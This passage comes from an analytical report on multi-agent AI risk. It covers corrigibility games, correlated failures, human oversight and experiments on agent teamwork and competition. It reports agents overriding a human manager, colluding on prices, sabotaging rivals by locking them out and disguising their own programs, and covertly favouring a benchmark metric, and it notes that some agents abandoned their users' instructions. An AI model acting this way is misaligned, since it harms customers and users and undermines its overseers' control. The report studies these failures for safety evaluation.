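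| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.39. It can get 0.41 by acting, because if it waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign. Agent 2 then also does better by acting, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both agents therefore override the manager, and each has a lower expected payoff than if both had waited. Both acting is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite choices where neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

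The decisive quantity is what an agent's action adds to what the other agent is already doing. For agent 1, when agent 2 acts, this is

z = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

Agent 1 estimates that z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the threshold for waiting falls to 0.16. The shared budget reduces the agent's doubt far more than its expected gain. If the values of the two campaigns added up, z would equal u₁ and the other campaign would make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in such additive cases, individual corrigibility carries over to groups of any size. But even a small departure from additivity can stop it from carrying over. If running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 would have an effective mean of 0.55 and would no longer wait when the other acted.

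The paper proves only that such failures exist. It also claims that failure is the norm across many ways of combining values, but leaves the supporting plots to an extended version. The analysis assumes that two agents share an overseer and the same actual payoff, know each other's estimates, choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agents that could talk might agree to wait. The failure also depends on the overseer making mistakes. If she always picked the best option, waiting could never make things worse, because it would only give her more to choose from.

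The advertising example is also a close call. Each agent alone prefers waiting by only 0.49 to 0.48, so a slightly more confident agent would have overridden the manager on its own. Agents can also override a human only if the system lets them. If the furniture shop's payment system rejects every large refund that lacks the supervisor's approval, the agents cannot issue one without her.

Separate organisations usually have separate overseers. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example, outside their formal model, of two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human guidance and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop had already extended the off-switch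 game to two agents in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). They covered narrower cases, including one in which only a defending agent has to be corrigible.

Anderson cites Agrawal and colleagues' result to support his broader claim that safety properties often fail to carry over to groups. Hammond co-wrote the Agrawal paper and works at the same foundation as Anderson, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

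### Failures with a shared cause

A company might use several agents so that the others can make up for one that fails, but this only works if they seldom fail together. Suppose that ten agents each fail in 1% of cases and that the system breaks if at least five fail in the same case. If the failures are independent, the probability is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, for k from 5 to 10,

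or about 2.4 in 100 million. Now suppose that half of each agent's failures come from a shared trigger, such as an ambiguous date, which occurs in 0.5% of cases and makes all ten agents fail. Each agent still fails 1% of the time, so every single-agent score is unchanged. But the system now breaks in about 0.5% of cases, some 200,000 times as often. Even if the trigger caused only 1% of each agent's failures, the system would break about once in 10,000 cases, roughly 4,000 times the independent rate.

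Testing the agents on the same cases would reveal the problem. In 10,000 cases, two agents would fail together about once if their failures were independent, and about 50 times if the trigger caused half of each agent's failures.

A shared cause of failure can make other designs more reliable. If the ten agents work in a chain and all must succeed, the chain fails in 9.6% of cases when failures are independent but in only 5.4% with the shared trigger, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. A shared cause is most dangerous where agents are supposed to outvote, check or replace one another.

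Hammond and colleagues expect shared causes of failure to be common because few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so many agents run on the same few. Different models also learn from much of the same data. Anderson describes two ways for misbehaviour to become correlated across agents. It can spread between agents through their messages, or many agents can react in the same way to something in a shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website. He recommends that the model monitoring an agent come from a different model family. That would help with a weakness peculiar to one family, but probably less with a false statement on a website that both models trust. Hammond and colleagues also suggest releasing updates gradually, which would limit how many agents acquire a new fault at once. Experiments are needed to measure how similar agents' failures are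 in practice.

### A person who makes the final decision

Similar arithmetic applies when a person decides whether to accept an AI system's advice. Suppose the system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. The person accepts 80% of these right answers, which gives 72 correct decisions, but rejects the other 18 and gets those cases wrong. She also rejects four of the ten wrong answers and finds the right one in half of those cases, which adds two correct decisions. Together they get 74 cases right, compared with 90 for the system alone.

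More vigilance about the system's errors could not have fixed this. Even if she had corrected all ten, the pair would have reached only 82%, because she had already discarded 18 right answers. As with the shop's refund claims, the pair beats the system only if the person corrects more answers than she spoils. If a is the system's accuracy, d the share of its wrong answers that she corrects and r the share of its right answers that she spoils, this means

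(1 − a)d > ar.

At 90% accuracy, d has to be more than nine times r, and at 99%, more than 99 times r. Here both are 20%. Accepting every answer would have raised the score to 90%, so automation bias would have improved her accuracy. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Her caution might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer could bankrupt the shop while spoiling a right one only delayed a parcel.

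This example also assumes that the person's habits stay the same whatever the system does. Lisanne Bainbridge challenged that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on human operators that drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch for rare faults and take over when the machine fails, but people are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, though a failure may demand more skill than normal operation did. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than people, an operator may be unable to judge in real time whether a decision is right.

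Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training. A supervisor who reviews forty requests a day from an agent that errs once in a thousand would see one error every 25 working days on average. She would have little practice recognising errors and little reason to expect one. So d may fall as a rises in the formula.

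Hammond and colleagues likewise warn that keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee control. In a 2003 case they cite, the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Neither this case nor Bainbridge's argument shows how often people miss errors, which has to be measured in studies of people who supervise AI systems.

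### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

A company that understands these risks may still be unable to control them if some of the agents belong to others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026) addresses this problem in a framework that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department. The framework sorts deployments by the minimum governance that interacting agents can be assumed to share.

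Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If the furniture shop ran both the agent that answers customers and the one that orders stock, it could change either or stop both. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. The shop and its suppliers might use a marketplace that requires agents to mark every message as an enquiry or an order. That rule would prevent the mix-up over the replacement table, but the shop could not impose it alone. In an open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The shop could still forbid its own agent from recording a sale without an order number, but it could not make an unknown supplier's agent issue one.

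Reid and colleagues argue that each step away from singular governance adds new kinds of failure and puts more of the remedies outside the deploying organisation's control. For evaluation, this means that a company can test all the agents in a system if it owns them, but otherwise the test may need other companies' cooperation or be impossible. Their framework is meant to help a company identify its situation, choose controls and decide whether to deploy. It also identifies risks that nobody can currently manage, but makes no policy recommendations.

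The framework deals mainly with how agents affect one another, but it also covers human oversight, including the danger that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene. Its selection of risks is weighted by current evidence, which Reid and colleagues acknowledge has gaps. A company can use the framework to decide what to look for, but not to calculate how likely a failure is.

### How often the conditions occur

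Theory can show what follows if half of all failures share a cause, if the values of two agents' actions do not add up, or if a supervisor overturns a fifth of an agent's right answers, but it cannot show how many deployed systems are like that. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare outside tightly controlled settings. They called for new ways to learn how likely and how severe the risks are, including studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. They chose their case studies to illustrate mechanisms, so the number of cases cannot be used to estimate how common each failure is.

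A tester can at least use the arithmetic behind the shop's sample of 60 suppliers' agents to work out how much testing a rarer risk requires. For a 95% chance of seeing a shared failure that occurs in 0.5% of cases, a tester needs about 600 cases drawn at random from real use. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000. Sandbox tests will not reveal a failure whose trigger exists only in live use, however many cases are run.

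## Experiments with AI agents that share a goal

Laboratory experiments can measure some quantities that theory leaves open, such as how much agents gain from working together and how often copies of one model make the same choice. In the simplest experiments, all the agents have the same goal, so if the group fails, the cause is the agents' abilities or how they work together.

### A group search for software flaws

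Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions. The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this group with its standard method, in which agents work in parallel without contact and each searches an assigned part of the code.

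Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and spent 27 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The independent agents found 21 flaws and spent 6.5 million. The cost per flaw was

27,000,000 / 266 ≈ 102,000 tokens for the group, and

6,500,000 / 21 ≈ 310,000 tokens for the independent agents.

When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the group and the independent agents seemed to use a similar number of tokens per flaw. Across all flaws, the group seemed to use about a third as many, but the independent agents had been told to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them.

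"Comparable" is a loose description. Half of 266 is 133, so the group used about 203,000 tokens per flaw, still a third fewer than the independent agents. Because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, chance could explain a gap of that size. The calculation also divides all the group's tokens by its core finds alone, although some of those tokens went to other code, and Anthropic does not say how many. The published figures therefore don't show which method uses fewer tokens per flaw on the same code.

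The experiment also changed two things at once, because the agents in the group could both talk to each other and choose where to search. Some or all of the gain may therefore have come from searching where flaws were plentiful. A third test, with 45 agents that could choose where to search but had no forum, would have separated the two effects. The agents did build tools and specialise in particular types of flaw, which suggests that working as a group helped, but Anthropic did not measure by how much.

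Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, so they found only nine that the group missed. The totals also depend on the agent that judged the group's reports, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that do not

A fairer comparison gives the team and the single agent the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used the same instructions, tools and total computing budget throughout, and varied the underlying model and the way the agents were organised. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

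- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their results without checking them.
- In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message one another.

This made 260 combinations, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

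| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Financial research gained most from teams of agents because the work divides naturally. One agent can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Planning in the video game Minecraft suffered because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which took no time to look up, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. These extra messages used up a budget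 that the agents needed for the task itself. Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less strongly than that. In their model, the effect is an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. This interaction was significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after they accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The result they cite as confirmation is for a different term, which shows only that teams tend to score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher. The threshold may still be a useful rule of thumb, since it matched the outcome in 15 of 16 comparisons (94%) on software repair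 and command-line tasks.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at about 53%, so independent teams failed only 1.18 times as often.

Larger teams also have more to discuss. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues infer that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents. However, their budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, while Anthropic's flaw search used about 600,000 per agent, so that limit may not apply to teams with larger budgets. In web development, *When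 the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. This measures efficiency and does not show that eight agents build the best website.

### Twelve hours building a game

Agents that search for flaws can mostly work independently, since a flaw missed by one agent does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also gave groups of agents a job whose parts had to fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic told some groups to form their own teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and in others named one agent chief executive to assign the work.

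Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, the share of code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. Agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as groups grew, and the drop was steepest for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

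Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the code-sharing figures show that each agent kept to its own files, so they mostly avoided the need to coordinate. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

Every group produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a speed people could not follow. A merge rate can help diagnose a problem, but the joint outcome here was the game, and neither measure of coordination predicted whether it was playable. Anthropic attributes the result partly to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination would not fix.

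### Why teams fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the records of about 200 runs by seven open-source systems to find out what goes wrong inside such teams. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six of the systems failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, but they were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. In the April 2025 version, 42% were specification issues, in which an agent disobeyed the task or its assigned role, repeated finished steps or did not know when to stop. Another 37% were misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification, withholding information or ignoring another agent's contributions. The remaining 21% were verification failures, in which the team stopped too early or checked its work badly.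 A second diagram in the same version gives 37%, 31% and 31% without explaining the difference, so the exact shares deserve little weight. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or stop too early, and the counts do not show how many failures teamwork caused.

Three annotators applying the categories agreed only weakly at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After they rewrote the definitions over three rounds, their kappa rose to 0.88. A language model acting as judge then agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77, so it can be used to sort far more runs than people could read.

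*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a paper on agents that consult stronger models, applies the taxonomy to more than 1,600 failed runs. The most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying work incorrectly. Ignored input was a substantial problem on software tasks when the agent didn't decide for itself when to consult, but a much smaller one on a benchmark of conversational agents. A company therefore can't assume that its own agents' errors will occur in the proportions that Cemri and colleagues found.

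Counts of failures also do not identify their causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer, and acknowledges that this leaves out problems in runs that ended correctly. If agents ignore one another just as often in successful runs, this behavior may do little harm.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. They cite their own fixes, which improved one system, ChatDev, by 15.6% but did not make it reliable. Anthropic's game-building test provides some evidence against this conjecture. Changing the agents' organisation through different instructions made little difference, while changing the model greatly affected how well they merged their work, though the better models still built bad games. But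 telling agents to follow a chief executive is a weak form of organisation, and Anthropic did not test, for example, a rule that blocked new work until agents had resolved their conflicts.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A team can also fail because its members do not use what they collectively know. Suppose four agents at the furniture shop must choose between two suppliers. All four know the same three points in favour of supplier A, and each also knows a different point in favour of supplier B. Each agent therefore knows more points in favour of A, even though the team as a whole knows four for B and only three for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and have long found that groups of people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

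Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, with groups of four agents choosing between two options in settings such as hiring, investment and buying property. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. For the other models, the figure was only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from tossing one coin for the whole group, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, which shows that the models could weigh the evidence but the groups failed to exchange and use it.

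*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents criticised one another's views until the group dropped a correct minority opinion. In another of the paper's cases, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones reached a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These single cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

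Greater trust in colleagues would help with hidden profiles but would be dangerous if one of them lied. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts followed a script, whereas a real liar might notice the agent's suspicion and change tactics, so this is closer to a test of one agent's judgement than to a full multi-agent evaluation.

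Anthropic warns that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at judging whom to believe without becoming more trusting or more suspicious in general.

### Copies that choose alike

Theory predicts that agents that share a model may fail together, and Anthropic found several cases of copies making identical choices. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents named their first code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures,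 although they could have warned one another.

Copies of an agent choosing the same branch name is a nuisance, but the same tendency did more damage when agents competed for a shared job queue. These examples show that copies can choose alike even with a huge range of options. They do not show how often copies fail together, which a tester would need to know to decide whether one agent can safely check another. Anthropic picked the examples as illustrations and had no comparison group of people doing the same tasks.

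Using different models is an obvious way to reduce shared errors, though it may lower performance. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams with mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. The trial measured success and did not test whether the mixed teams' errors were less correlated, so a mixed team could still be worthwhile where a shared error would be serious.

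### Information that passes between agents

Suppose the customer with the cracked table says she needs a replacement by Saturday because her father is coming home from hospital. The shop's customer-service agent could pass all of this on to the agent that orders stock, which needs only the date. A tester who read only the final reply to the customer would miss the leak.

*AgentLeak* (2026) is a benchmark for such cases, with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Its developers analysed 4,979 runs with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams of agents leaked private information in 68.9% of cases when the developers counted messages between agents and shared memory as well as the final output. Counting only the final output makes teams appear to protect privacy better than single agents, with leaks in 27.2% of cases compared with 43.2%.

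If that total counts each run once, 41.7% of all runs leaked information between agents but produced a clean final output. These runs make up more than half of those that would pass a check of final outputs. Testing each agent alone would also miss the leaks, because there would be no other agent to receive the information. Li and colleagues list leaks between agents among the risks that single-agent tests cannot predict.

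The 68.9% is not directly comparable to the single agent's 43.2%, because it covers more places where a leak could occur. Internal leaks also vary in seriousness. If the shop owns both agents and deletes their messages, the hospital remark may do little harm, but sending the same message to a supplier's agent would put it in another company's records. The result comes from teams in which a coordinator directs workers, and teams with other structures may leak more or less.

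### Newer models and realistic teams

Newer models do better on some measures of teamwork, but the gains are uneven. Anthropic found that models improved steadily at spotting the lying scout and clearly at merging code. On hidden profiles, most of the progress came with one model, Mythos 5. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on shared files, and no model built a good game.

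Some of this progress may have little to do with teamwork. In the flaw search, a group using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws and a group using Opus 4.8 found 41, but Mythos Preview may be better at finding flaws alone. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher in every structure, including a single agent working alone. The hidden-profile result is better evidence of progress in teamwork, because even the models whose groups did badly could solve the problem alone.

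Anthropic tested only its own Claude models, mostly in groups of copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. It expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more in their behaviour, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. Such agents would make identical choices less often, but they could misunderstand each other more often, as in the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, where two differently trained agents blocked an ambulance. Anthropic also chose which results to publish about products it sells. Many of the published results are unflattering, which makes deliberate selection in the models' favour less likely, but an outside group would still need to repeat the tests.

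The runs were also short. A 12-hour project gives agents little time to build reputations with one another or to inherit work from an agent since replaced. The furniture shop's agents might work together for months. In that time, a supplier could change its model or the shop could change its refund policy, while old messages stayed in the agents' shared memory.

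## Experiments with AI agents whose goals conflict

Agents that work for different companies usually have different aims. If three suppliers each use an AI agent to sell tables to a furniture shop, each agent gains by winning the order, but all three gain if prices stay high. Researchers call this a mixed-motive situation because the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. A mixed-motive test gives each agent its own aim and measures the outcome for everyone. That should include people outside the game, since the suppliers' agents may cooperate at the shop's expense.

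### How competition lowers prices

Many of these tests use the Bertrand game, a standard economic model of price competition. Several sellers offer the same good, each sets a price without knowing what the others will charge, and buyers choose the cheapest.

Suppose three suppliers can each get a table for $100, and shops buy 30 tables a week. If all three charge $150, each sells ten tables and earns $500. A supplier that drops its price to $149 sells all 30 and earns $1,470. Its rivals then have the same reason to charge $148, and the cuts stop only near $100, the competitive price, where a further cut would mean a loss.

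Sellers who meet every week can avoid this. Each may keep charging $150 because it expects the others to answer a cut with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit. Undercutting then brings $1,470 once, while restraint brings $500 a week and overtakes it in the third week. With n sellers who share a total weekly profit π, restraint pays if

(π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is the weight a seller gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. Three sellers need a δ of at least 2/3 and eight need 7/8, so collusion should be harder in larger groups. Economists speak of tacit collusion when sellers keep prices up through such expectations without ever discussing them.

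### Pricing agents with and without a private channel

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each paying the same wholesale price and aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already reported market division, another way to avoid competing, in a game where firms choose how much of several goods to produce.

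Anthropic then removed all direct communication and left only a public board of listings. The agents matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But competition in a Bertrand game also leads to identical prices, equal to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched price was above the wholesale price of 10, which is the figure needed to distinguish collusion from competition. It also doesn't give results by group size, so readers can't tell whether eight agents find it harder to collude than three.

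An older experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), did measure price levels. Two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds and could communicate only through their prices. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next round. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the rival was an AI. The two products differed slightly, so the seller with the higher price kept some customers and the competitive price was above cost. For a good that costs 1, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a price of about 1.92 for a monopolist that owned both firms.

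Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that goal, while the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. With the reminder about lower prices, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the instructions that repeated the profit goal, prices were higher and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The researchers repeated the profit-focused version in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, so the pattern isn't limited to the older model.

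When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. Yet GPT-4 set high prices as soon as it had a competitor. A merchant could not learn this by asking the model, and GPT-4 would have passed a test made up of such questions.

### Collusion or ordinary adaptation

Whether high prices without communication count as collusion depends partly on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition, in which learning algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to do so. By that standard, their agents colluded. A stricter definition also requires that the agents keep prices high because they expect that cutting them would start a price war.

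The agents' notes provide some evidence for this. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence that warned against price wars, and had the agent set its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences that recommended undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect of one sentence is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between 1.69 and the competitive price.

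The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, an agent charged about 0.10 less for every 1.00 less its rival had charged in the previous round. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. However, a competitor that cares only about the current round would also lower its price if its rival did. According to the demand formula, it should charge about 1.57 if its rival charges 1.69, and 1.47 if its rival charges 1.47. It would therefore match roughly 40% of its rival's change, compared with about 10% for the agents.

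Another of their experiments paired one agent from each set of instructions. The agent whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more, so any response from its rival was too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. Some prices in the main experiment exceeded the monopoly level and were therefore higher than a well-run cartel would set. The agents may have kept prices high partly because they did not try enough lower prices to learn what a cut would earn.

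These results are good evidence that the agents priced above the competitive level, but only moderate evidence of tacit collusion in the strict sense. A more direct test would be to force one agent to cut its price for a few rounds. If the other agent retaliated and then returned to the high price, that would suggest a punishment strategy. The same test would help interpret Anthropic's matched prices.

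The shop pays too much for its tables either way, but the distinction matters to a competition authority that has to decide whether anyone broke the law. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who argued in May 2026 that a company can't defend itself by saying "the model did it".

### Competition for a shared resource

Cooperation among sellers in a pricing game harms their customers, but in other mixed-motive games everyone would be better off if the agents cooperated. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that request a place more often are more likely to get one, but their requests also use up capacity that every agent needs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

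Anthropic reports those numbers for a single run and doesn't say how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed. The damage also depends on the system's design. A limit of one request per agent per second would have prevented most of the traffic, regardless of the agents' goals. A tester who used only one agent could miss the need for that limit, because one agent's repeated requests might do little harm.

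Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but communication does not guarantee cooperation. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. In the pricing game, by contrast, agents with a private channel quickly agreed to restrain themselves. Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail about either game to explain the difference.

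### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents may also conflict because people gave them tasks that can't all succeed. Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times per model.

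Every model it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another, shutting rivals out of the machine, stopping their programs and disguising their own. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, in which all but one gave up;
- truce, in which all agreed on a way to end the conflict;
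- no settlement within the four hours.

About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful the runs were because it reflects only how they ended. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. A real server could have been down in the meantime, and the owner of a locked account might not consider the later apology a full remedy. The results would be more informative if they also included how many runs involved sabotage, how long it lasted and whether the agents undid all of it.

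A truce may also fail the users who gave the agents their instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour it, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be shopping for a metric. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. If each user had a good reason for wanting a different language, the three agents had settled a disagreement that their users should have settled. Anthropic counts this as a truce, though pausing to ask the users would have been better.

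### Vending machines in competition

The pricing and sabotage tests each isolate one kind of conflict, while Vending-Bench Arena, from the startup Andon Labs, combines several over a simulated year. It is the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent runs a vending machine business and the score is averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and transfer money, but each tries to maximize its own final bank balance.

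Competing agents have agreed on prices in several rounds. According to Claude World, a website that summarised the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 in July for drinks that cost the agents $1.50, then charged $2.14 once its rivals had agreed.

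In the Bertrand game, a seller can earn more by breaking a price agreement. If 90 buyers split evenly among three machines at $2.15, each seller earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If one seller cuts its price to $2.14 and all 90 buy from it, it earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. Each buyer saves only a cent at first, and buyers benefit substantially only if the cut sets off further cuts. A tester who counted agreements would therefore overestimate the harm to customers if agents often broke them, while one who counted betrayals might wrongly conclude that competition was working.

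Some press reports confused two results from July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents a final balance of $11,182 as the outcome of competition among machines. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a business alone. In the Arena round, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000. Sol finished first with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished behind Opus 5 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but pseudonyms hid which models they were.

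Collusion has not declined steadily with each new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and also made less money. A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations run inside the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 10% of the time with so few runs. Andon Labs also notes that Fable 5 dealt with other agents much more in general, which may explain some of the difference.

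### Markets with agents on both sides

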